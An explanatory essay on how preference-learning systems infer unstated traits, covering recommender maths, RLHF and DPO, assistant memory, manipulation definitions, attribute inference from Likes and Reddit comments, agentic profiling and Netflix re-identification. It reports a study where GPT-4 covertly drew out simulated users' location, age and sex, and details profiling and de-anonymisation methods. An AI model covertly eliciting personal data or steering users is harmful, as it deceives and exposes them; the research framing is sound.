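# Privacy, manipulation and the inference of unstated preferences in systems that learn what people want

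## How systems learn what people want

A preference-learning system estimates what people want from their choices, words or feedback, and acts on the estimate. Video feeds, online shops and advertising networks have worked this way for decades, and chat assistants now do too. Much of their evidence is indirect, such as a purchase, a search, an hour of viewing or a passing remark. Engineers turn this evidence into predictions in three main ways. They fit a list of numbers to each person, they train a language model on people's judgements of its answers, or they have an assistant keep notes on its user. Many products combine these methods.

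### Recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which items to show each person. One way to build it is to describe the items by hand. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of the Music Genome Project, in which a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering needs no such descriptions. It looks for patterns across people, using only a record of what each person rated, bought or watched. For example, if Joe liked three films, and the other viewers who liked them all liked *Saving Private Ryan* too, the system recommends it to Joe.

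The most influential version is matrix factorisation. Its input is a table with a row for each person and a column for each film, mostly empty, because any one person rates few films. The system gives each film $i$ a list of numbers $q_i$ and each person $u$ a list $p_u$, typically 20 to 100 numbers long, and predicts a rating as

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{\top} p_u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating over all films, $b_i$ is how far this film's ratings usually sit above or below that average, and $b_u$ is the same for this person's ratings. For Joe, a harsh critic, and *Titanic*, a popular film, Koren and colleagues get 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars before accounting for Joe's own taste. The last term adds his taste as a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results.

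Suppose each list has only two entries. The first runs from films geared towards women (−1) to films geared towards men (+1), and the second from escapist (−1) to serious (+1). A viewer called Gus is at (1, −1). *Dumb and Dumber*, also at (1, −1), scores 2 for him. *The Color Purple*, at (−1, 1), scores −2, and *Braveheart*, at (1, 1), scores 0. The system therefore predicts that Gus will love the first film, hate the second and find the third about average, even if he has rated none of them.

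Nobody chooses these numbers or labels the axes they define. In training, the system predicts a known rating, measures the error, and adjusts both lists to reduce it, with a penalty on large values so that it does not just memorise the table. When Koren and colleagues plotted the strongest axis in Netflix's ratings, it ran from lowbrow comedy and horror for a male or adolescent audience to serious films with strong female leads. *Recommender Systems*, a 2023 primer, cautions that such factors need not match any trait a human would name. A list of tastes can therefore contain personal information that nobody entered, in a form that is hard to interpret.

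The same arithmetic is still in use. X, formerly Twitter, released the code of its feed in January 2026. According to ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post*, one part of the system turns a user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and dot products of these lists are used to select candidate posts from accounts the user does not follow. A larger model then ranks the candidates by the probability that the user will engage with them, the trade outlet PPC Land reported. The feed therefore uses predicted engagement, such as likes and replies, as a proxy for what the user wants.

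### Language models trained on comparisons

A language model trained only on internet text can continue any text, good or bad. To steer it, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. For example, a labeller might see two replies to "How do I tell my landlord the heating is broken?", a short draft letter and a lecture on tenancy law, and pick the letter. The pair, with the letter marked as the better reply, becomes one training example.

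The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the letter scores 2 and the lecture scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of choices go to the letter. Only the gap counts. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can show which answer people like more without showing whether they like either.

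A reward model is a neural network trained to produce these scores. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from.

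Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward, the best language model $\pi$ under that penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. That sum is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Write $s(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for an answer $y$, which measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

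$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

DPO makes the chosen answer more likely than it was at the start and the rejected one less likely, and it adjusts the model most on pairs the model still ranks the wrong way round. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the formula gives the labeller's choice even odds. If training doubles the probability of the letter and halves that of the lecture, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 the odds become two to one. DPO still produces an estimate of what people prefer, but the estimate is inside the language model, where nobody can examine it separately.

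Thumbs-up buttons provide a less precise signal. A developer can train a reward model to predict these ratings and then proceed as in RLHF, but each rating applies to a single answer and doesn't show what the user would have preferred.

Both methods usually learn a single set of preferences, pooled from everyone who gave feedback. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out that this feedback has typically come from fewer than 100 people, while hundreds of millions use the resulting systems. They describe personalisation as one change to the mathematics. An ordinary language model predicts the next word from the words so far, and a personalised one also uses the identity of the user.

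### Assistants that keep a user model

*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes several ways to give a model information about its user. The simplest is to add earlier messages to the prompt behind the scenes. Products with long-term memory store past chats, or summaries of them, and retrieve what seems relevant in a later session. Some products also use other AI models to condense a person's behaviour into a profile, which may be a string of numbers much like a recommender's. The main model usually stays the same for everybody, and the profile is supplied with the prompt. All of this information, whether notes, profile or numbers, makes up the user model.

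ChatGPT's memory has come to depend less on clear cues from users. The April 2024 version relied mostly on such cues, as when a user asked it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. If the user later asked for a packing list, ChatGPT could produce one for the tropics. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that draws on chat history and organises memories automatically. The version that OpenAI launched in June 2026 bases its whole memory system on that process, picks up context that people mention in passing, and gives users a summary to review.

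*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from inference. A memory is a fact the user supplied, whether the system stores it word for word or in paraphrase, and an inference is a conclusion the user never stated. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to help draft a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. The fact that she asked for sick leave is a memory. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a language model with general knowledge of workplaces can plausibly guess at all three. It first extracts facts from her messages, then draws conclusions from those facts. In a fuller version of the case, the user mentions a recurring fever and offers to send a client some work that night, and the system concludes, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work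 while ill.

A recommender has the same two layers. The facts are its record of ratings, purchases and viewing, and the conclusions are the list of numbers fitted to that record. A person can recognise a wrong rating, but a fitted number is much harder to dispute because nobody has named what it measures.

Personalisation also depends on inference, so a rule against inferring anything unstated would remove most of what these products offer. A recommender restricted to stated preferences could offer people little beyond what they had already asked for, and most people rate too few things to describe their taste. For language models, Kirk and colleagues list gains such as reaching a useful answer in fewer prompts and having a tutor that fits its explanations to what the student already knows. Assistants that act unprompted depend on inference even more, since their appeal is that the user no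 longer has to explain the situation each time.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

If the systems cannot avoid inference, privacy cannot require that nobody learns anything. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether it fits depends on the kind of information, the setting, who receives it and on what terms. Alice's manager may properly learn of her illness as grounds for leave. Passing the same fact to an advertiser or an insurer breaks the norms, even though Alice wrote it down herself and no one stole it.

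The theory is a little harder to apply to inferences, because Alice never shared the conclusion, so no act of sharing set the terms for its use. One reasonable reading is that the norms that apply to her messages also apply to conclusions drawn from them. On that reading, an assistant may use a guess about Alice's health to soften the tone of her email but may not pass the guess on. Monteiro and colleagues note that removing names or applying differential privacy (a mathematical guarantee that a system's output hardly depends on any one person's data) cannot fully deal with such failures, which can occur even when no stored text leaks.

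### What people say, do and would endorse

"Preference" covers several things that these systems easily confuse. A stated preference is one the person expresses, such as a star rating, a setting or an instruction. A preference inferred from behaviour is an interpretation of what the person did. Koren and colleagues give repeated actions more weight because a one-off purchase may have nothing to do with taste. Repetition makes it more likely that the behaviour reflects a want, but it does not show whether the person is glad to have that want.

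That further question concerns the preferences a person would endorse on reflection. Someone may give documentaries five stars, watch short clips until two in the morning, and wish they had gone to bed at eleven. The ratings and the viewing log record the first two facts but not the wish. Kirk and colleagues therefore do not claim that personalised models, especially those that learn from implicit signals, deliver what users would judge to be in their own interest.

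One remedy is to ask people what they want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. They also acknowledge that this approach has limits, because a platform that earns money from attention has a direct conflict of interest over some of the answers.

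Preferences also change over time. The 2009 recommender already allowed for this by letting each person's list of numbers vary, so that a fan of psychological thrillers could become a fan of crime dramas. The equation tracks the change but has no term for what caused it, and the recommender's own choices may be part of the cause.

### Manipulation

Philosophers still disagree about when influencing someone's preferences amounts to manipulation. Carroll and colleagues compare the rival accounts in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Susser and co-authors require the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly, and to exploit weaknesses in how a person decides. Baron requires only that the manipulator have an aim and be reckless about the means, so a person can manipulate someone without realising it. Kenton and co-authors, writing about language agents, leave out intent and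 consider whether the person's response benefits the system, whether it bypassed rational deliberation, and what consequences it had. They concede that their definition could include a harmless story that plays on the emotions.

Each element is hard to apply to software. A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its reward in training, but it may never discover the rewarded behaviour, or may find it by chance. Requiring intent would exclude the accidental cases. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about machine minds, but there is no agreed test for whether a system meets it.

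Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows and assents, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not assent. Manipulation doesn't require lying. Someone can keep a friend off a flight by mentioning recent plane crashes that really happened. But people can be ignorant of many things about a system, including how it was trained and that it is running at all, and it is unclear which kind should count. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes backfires.

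Harm is the most contested of the four. Making organ donation the default on a form raises registrations through inertia, and many people would call that a benefit. Some researchers avoid this dispute by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a program that orders maths exercises, because its purpose is to change what students believe.

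Recent work tends to emphasise hidden aims. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that user. This definition fits a chatbot with a secret sponsor better than a video feed, because most viewers know that the feed is designed to keep them watching, but not how it does so. Defining manipulation as influence that is typically covert and that works against a person's interests or bypasses their judgement would cover both cases. This broader definition does not require proof of intent, which nobody can yet measure reliably, and it need not count influence that people knowingly ask for as manipulation.

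## Working out what people never said

A system that adapts to one person, whether to help or to manipulate them, has to infer most of the information it needs about them. This includes unstated preferences, such as a dislike of spicy food, and often personal facts, such as income, health or religion. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for working out personal facts from data that does not state them. In practice, this overlaps with inferring preferences. For example, a sudden interest in prenatal vitamins is both a shopping preference and strong evidence of a pregnancy.

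### How weak signals add up

Suppose 5% of an online grocer's customers are vegetarian, and in a given month 40% of the vegetarians and 10% of everyone else buy tofu. Out of 10,000 customers, 200 of the 500 vegetarians buy tofu, along with 950 of the other 9,500. The chance that a tofu buyer is vegetarian is 200 in 1,150, or about 17%. That is more than triple the original 5%, but a system that labelled every tofu buyer a vegetarian would still be wrong about five times out of six.

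Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easy to repeat. It multiplies the odds before the signal by the ratio of how common the signal is in the two groups:

$$\frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{no trait}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{P(\text{trait})}{P(\text{no trait})}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{trait})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{no trait})}$$

The odds start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The tofu raises them to 4 to 19, which is the same 17%. Suppose the customer also follows a vegan cook and searches for iron-rich lentils, and that each of these is again four times as common among vegetarians. The odds rise to 16 to 19 (46%) and then to 64 to 19 (77%). Together, three hints that are inconclusive alone support a fairly confident guess.

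However, only about 32 of the 500 vegetarians give all three signals, along with nine or ten other customers. A system's guesses can be fairly reliable for a small group and still miss most of the people who have the trait.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Among vegetarians, buying tofu must not make a person more likely to follow the cook, and the same must hold among everyone else. Real signals overlap, and in the extreme case the shop, the bank and a loyalty scheme all report the same tofu purchase. The true probability is then still 17%, but a system that counts three signals arrives at 77%. With a milder overlap, where each later signal is only one and a half times as common among vegetarians as among everyone else once the tofu purchase is known, the odds end at 9 to 19, or 32% rather than 77%. The error grows with the number of signals,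 and a record of online behaviour can contain hundreds.

Statistical models can correct for much of this by fitting the weights of all the signals together, so that overlapping signals aren't treated as independent. Fitting the weights requires a large group of people whose true answers are already recorded.

### What Facebook Likes gave away

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality and shared their profiles, test results and Likes. Likes were public marks of approval that users gave to pages, bands, brands and so on. The volunteers had an average of 170 Likes each, and together their Likes covered 55,814 different items.

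The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. They compressed it with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to the matrix factorisation that recommenders use, so that 100 numbers described each person, or 30 for a few traits with less data. They used regression models to predict each trait from these numbers, and tested every model on people left out of its training data.

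They scored predictions of the yes-or-no traits by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model correctly tells which is which when given one random person from each of two groups, such as a man and a woman. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Groups the model told apart | AUC | Make-up of the labelled sample |
|---|---|---|
| African American and white users | 0.95 | 14% and 73% |
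| Men and women | 0.93 | 62% women |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 | 4.3% gay |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 | 65% liberal |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 | 90% Christian |
| Lesbian and straight women | 0.75 | 2.4% lesbian |
| Single or not; use of tobacco, alcohol or drugs | 0.65–0.73 | 49% single; 30%, 50% and 21% users |
| Parents together or apart before the user was 21 | 0.60 | 56% together |

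Press accounts of such results can easily misreport an AUC of 0.88 as "88% accurate". The figure means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the model scores the gay man higher 88% of the time. In real use nobody supplies such pairs, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. A rough calculation for 1,000 men with that same share assumes that the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups and that the cut-off is set to catch half the gay men. The model would then flag about 22 gay men and about 46 straight men, so roughly two-thirds of those flagged would be straight.

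For traits on a scale, the measure of accuracy was the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. When the same people took the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so for this one trait a person's Likes were nearly as informative as the test.

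Few of the useful signals were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular items that were slightly more common in one group, such as Britney Spears. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no apparent reason. People therefore cannot keep a trait private just by avoiding pages that mention it. Kosinski and colleagues also found that a single random Like gave better predictions than guessing, and that each further Like improved them less than the one before.

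The volunteers were young, with an average age of 25.6, and some of the labels were crude. The researchers took sexual orientation from the profile field "Interested in" and judged ethnicity from profile pictures. But later work suggests that the results for traits measured on a scale were typical. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis that found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation between people, which is useful to an advertiser who buys millions of impressions but is a poor basis for a decision about any one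 person.

### Language models that read between the lines

The Facebook method needed thousands of people who had already answered the question. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) needed no such group. They gave ordinary language models a person's Reddit comments and asked them to guess eight attributes and give reasons. In one of their invented examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection while waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. It made this link from general knowledge, without the training on volunteers' answers that the Facebook models needed.

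To measure accuracy, the researchers sampled 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums likely to contain personal details. They read the comments themselves, recorded every attribute they could work out, and rated how certain they were of each. They could see the forum names and, for the hardest cases, use search engines, while the nine models saw only the comments.

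GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%), followed by place of birth (92.7%), relationship status (91.5%), location (86.2%), age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). Larger models did better. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

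These scores measure agreement with careful human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users for the true answers. The readers often found nothing to record. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the test used only the 1,066, about a quarter, that the readers felt at least fairly sure of. Just 40 of those were about income. So GPT-4 could usually find what a careful human could find, but that doesn't mean it could tell the income of most people on Reddit.

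Accuracy also varies with the text and the model. *Stop Tracking Me!* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of about 50% for open models without a defence. When a commercial tool removed every explicit place name from the Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only to about 55%, because dialect and local habits remained.

A chatbot can also try to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly trying to find out where the user lived, their age and their sex. Other copies played users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented profiles, the chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test it on real people, who might be more guarded than simulated users or much less so.

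Models can also use photographs to infer private attributes. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on more than 500 invented social media users, each with posts, pictures and twelve private attributes. As one would expect, pictures helped most with attributes such as appearance, where Qwen's score rose from about 1 out of 100 with text alone to about 34 with pictures. Gemini scored nearly 100 on users' sex. The models were also faster and more accurate than human investigators. But language models wrote the posts and the picture prompts, and also marked the answers. Clues written by one model may be unusually easy for another to find, so these scores are weaker evidence about real accounts than the Reddit scores are.

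People are bad at predicting what a language model can infer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to do this for short snippets, and the participants did only a little better than chance. This weakens the argument that people who choose to post a text accept what can be inferred from it, because most of them can't tell which texts reveal something.

### Agents that assemble profiles

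The Reddit study began with comments that somebody had already collected. An AI agent, a language model that can search the web and act in several steps, can also do the collecting. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, treat this aggregation as a privacy risk separate from attribute inference, because each fact may already be public and the harm comes from combining them. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in the code of a web page. Websites often ask for such details in security questions. There is little research on aggregation. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the past decade, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks.

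*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Its program starts with a name and an employer. It writes search queries, scores each result for relevance and novelty, reads the promising pages and pictures, and records what it finds in a file. It corrects or deletes entries when new evidence contradicts them, and uses the file to write better queries for the next round. The researchers ran it on 30 computer scientists who had consented, and people then checked every fact.

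| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Program with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Program with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

A profile from Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. The program met a refusal for 30% of the targets with GPT-4o and for about 3% with the other two models. The facts came from the web rather than from what the models had memorised, since the same kinds of model without a search tool produced only a few facts per person, nearly all false.

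Computer scientists have unusually many public papers and staff pages, so Chen and colleagues regard these results as close to a worst case. They therefore ran the program with GPT-4.1 on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. People who volunteer for a privacy study may not be typical either, but unlike the Reddit labellers, they knew the correct answers.

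In one case, the program followed a link from a participant's homepage to a social media account about hobbies. Location tags showed that the weekday posts came from cafés around a workplace in one city and the weekend posts from another city. The participant also regularly reviewed expensive restaurants in both. From these posts the program inferred the weekly commute, the location of the family home and a bracket for the person's wealth. The participant confirmed all of it and was shocked, because no single post had contained any of it. The same technique can attach a name to an anonymous account.

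### Preferences that come out in conversation

A model can build a profile of facts about somebody without knowing what they want. Two recent benchmarks, or standard tests, measure how well models infer what people want from such facts, which has proved harder than building the profile.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant asks the right questions. One language model plays a user with one to three hidden preferences, and answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. The assistant can ask up to ten questions, one at a time. After every answer it drafts a reply to the user's request, and a third model judges whether the draft satisfies all the hidden preferences. In one case the user asks for restaurants in Mumbai but doesn't say that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question.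 Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals before asking about diet in its fifth.

Success ranged from 32% to 98%, and the topic mattered more than the model. With three hidden preferences, every assistant succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions, which have standard things to ask, but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. In the most common failures, the assistant found the preference but later contradicted what the user had said or followed it only in part. In a summarising task, most success rates rose to between 96% and 100% when the simulated user could comment on drafts unprompted. All four assistants were small models that are now well out of date, so the absolute scores probably understate what current products can do.

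In that test the user eventually states the preference because the assistant asks. In *PersonaMem-v2*, by Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), the assistant doesn't ask. They invented 1,000 people with more than 20,000 preferences between them, and scattered the evidence through long chats about other things. For instance, someone asks for help polishing an email that happens to mention what they like to eat. Much later the person asks for a recommendation, and the model must choose among four sensible replies, only one of which suits this user. Guessing would score 25%.

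The leading OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-5, scored 37% to 48%. A context window large enough for the whole conversation did not solve the problem, but models built for step-by-step reasoning did better, which suggests that the difficulty was in interpreting the clues. Jiang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding it for correct, personalised answers, and it reached 53%. A version that worked only from a short set of notes it had written about the user, instead of the full history, reached 55%. The skill therefore takes little compute to train, at least on this test. However, the training and test questions came from the same process, in which GPT-5 both wrote and checked them, so some of the gain may come from learning how GPT-5 hides a clue. PersonaMem-v2 was still in use as a hard test in September 2026, when *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via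 Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) used it to evaluate a new memory system.

The models did worse on preferences that run against the stereotype for someone's background and on preferences that had changed, as when a user who once wanted vegetarian recipes takes up a fitness routine and asks for high-protein meals. They also confused the user's tastes with those of other people whose messages the user had pasted in.

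Bayes' rule implies that a system will have trouble inferring unusual tastes when it has little evidence about an individual, because its estimate will stay close to the group average. This keeps the total number of errors low, but the errors fall mostly on people who differ from their group. The personalisation they receive is in effect a stereotype of that group.

### Turning observations into claims about a person

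Some systems store their guesses as sentences, each with a confidence score. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that observes someone's computer use through screenshots, notifications and files, and builds one user model that any assistant can consult. It separates observations from propositions, much as Monteiro and colleagues separate memories from inferences. From observations such as repeated searches for hiking trails in Colorado and visits to outdoor shops, it might infer the proposition "Enjoys outdoor activities, and is interested in hiking in Colorado".

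The system gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, based on the amount and quality of the evidence for it. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the claim that a friend has invited the user to a wedding gets 1.0. The claim that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4, because nothing on the screen mentions a suit. When new observations arrive, the system retrieves related earlier ones and revises its claims.

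The sentence about the suit is easy to dispute, unlike a recommender's list of numbers. Its confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about four in ten claims scored 0.4 turn out to be true. A language model estimates the score without multiplying explicit odds, but it can make the same mistake about overlapping evidence. The invitation, the calendar entry and the reminder the day before may look like three separate signs that the user cares about the wedding, even though the entry and reminder both come from the invitation. If an assistant then receives "needs a suit" without the 0.4, it has no reason to treat the claim as a guess.

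### When the inference is wrong

Debates about privacy usually concern true facts that reach the wrong people, but false inferences do a different kind of damage, which better secrecy does not repair. Kosinski and colleagues discuss an American retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records and sent out matching vouchers. If the vouchers reach an unmarried woman whose family would punish her for a pregnancy, she is in danger whether or not the prediction is right. If it is wrong, she also has to disprove a claim she never made, to people who may trust the shop's data more than her word.

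Even accurate systems make many false inferences. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the profiling program of Chen and colleagues was right 93% of the time, which still leaves about seven false statements in a file of 96. With GPT-4.1, it produced about 21. A reader can't easily pick out the false statements, and the true ones around them make them more believable. The human experts found far less but made no errors.

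False alarms are a bigger problem when a trait is rare. The Bayesian example and the calculation about gay men both show that most of the people a system flags may not have the trait, even if the system ranks people well. A false alarm costs an advertiser a fraction of a cent. But when an employer screens applicants or a government looks for dissidents, a false alarm could lose someone a job or their freedom, and they may never learn why. So even if an error rate is acceptable for choosing films, the same inference may not be acceptable elsewhere.

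To correct an inference about themselves, users need to see it and the evidence behind it, which most systems do not allow. If a chatbot shows a saved note that a user has moved to Leeds, the user can delete it. But an unstated assumption that the user is poor or lonely may affect the tone and content of many answers without ever appearing as a statement the user could deny.

### How people react to inferences about themselves

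Monteiro and colleagues studied what happens when people do get that view. They adapted the design of the general user model to chat histories and built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT conversations and shows each one beside the messages that led to it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried it on their own histories. In each of six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals, participants picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of those remaining. Each participant rated twelve inferences, except one who had only eleven, for a total of 215 ratings.

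The usual reaction was curiosity. On a five-point scale, participants rated their interest at 4.33 on average and how upset they were at 1.67. Their average comfort with an inference was about 4. One participant compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns they would have missed in the raw logs. Participants judged the accuracy of the inferences themselves, which is rare, and rated 77% accurate.

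Despite the averages, fourteen of the eighteen participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. The 23 such inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected. One woman was startled that the system had concluded she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't realised that her earlier conversations could lead to it.

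Misrepresentation made participants uncomfortable more often than exposure did. They were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate. The inaccurate ones often came from text that was not about the user. One person had pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the user. In another case, the tool inferred a lasting habit from a single request. The accurate but unwelcome inferences concerned topics such as gender identity and unpublished research.

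Participants also objected when the system used information in ways that did not match their reason for sharing it. One had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business" and did not want the system to record an interest in acting. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. These objections fit the theory of contextual integrity, because the participants had accepted one use of the text when they typed it and did not think they had accepted others.

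Eighteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. Even if they had been a random sample, fourteen out of eighteen would be compatible with anything from about 55% to 91% of users. But they were young, knew a lot about AI and had volunteered to let a tool analyse their chats, which the most worried users would probably refuse to do. The 215 ratings are not independent opinions either, since each person gave about twelve. The tool selected half the inferences for their sensitivity, so the share that caused discomfort does not apply to a whole chat history. The inferences also came from the researchers' own software, which may draw different conclusions from those that ChatGPT draws internally. A study this small can still find kinds of objection that a survey designer might not have thought of, such as the complaint about pasted text, and show the reasoning behind them.

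It can also support comparisons in which the same people judge the same inference in different situations, because personal differences then largely cancel out. The clearest result comes from such a comparison. Participants rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations. Comfort fell to 2.58 when advertisers used it to target them, and to 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on their behalf. Even the nine participants with the strongest general concern about privacy averaged 3.56 for the AI company. Several explained that they had chosen to deal with that company and got something in return, but had made no such arrangement with advertisers. Some feared that advertisers would exploit a known weakness, such as a health problem or a worry about status.

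The questions always paired a recipient with a purpose, so the figures don't distinguish dislike of advertisers from dislike of advertising. No question covered an AI company that sells advertisements itself and targets them using its own inferences, where the recipient is the AI company but the purpose is advertising.

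## What the training data and the trained model reveal

To learn what people want, a company records what they choose. Even after the company removes their names, it can be possible to link a record to the person it describes, which is known as re-identification. A company that never publishes its records can still leak some of them, because the recommendations and models it builds from them can reveal information about individual people.

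### How a few films identify a subscriber

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm. It gave contestants 100,480,507 dated ratings from 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, with a number in place of each name. Netflix told them even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

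Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that a stranger who knew only a few of a Netflix subscriber's film ratings could identify that person's record in an anonymized dataset. This was possible because the data is so sparse that two people's lists rarely overlap much. For most subscribers, the overlap with any other person was at most half of the films that either had rated.

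A rough calculation shows how few ratings it can take to identify a subscriber. Suppose a colleague mentions a film that 5,000 subscribers rated. If those ratings were spread evenly over the six years of data, only about 16 would fall within three days of a given date, and perhaps five of those would have the same number of stars. Adding the date and stars for a second film would almost always narrow these to one person. Real ratings are less evenly spread, but two ordinary ratings can still match only one subscriber.

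To allow for mistakes in what the attacker knows, Narayanan and Shmatikov gave every record $r$ in the table a score:

$$\text{score}(r)=\sum_i \frac{1}{\log n_i}\left(e^{-|\text{gap in stars}|/1.5}+e^{-|\text{gap in days}|/30}\right)$$

The sum covers the films $i$ the attacker knows about, and $n_i$ is the number of subscribers who rated each one. (The paper omits the minus signs and absolute values from the exponents, but the formula needs them for closer matches to score higher.) Obscure films count for more, so a film with 1,000 raters has five-thirds the weight of one with 100,000. If the attacker's information about a rating is off by one star and two weeks, the match still gets 57% of full credit.

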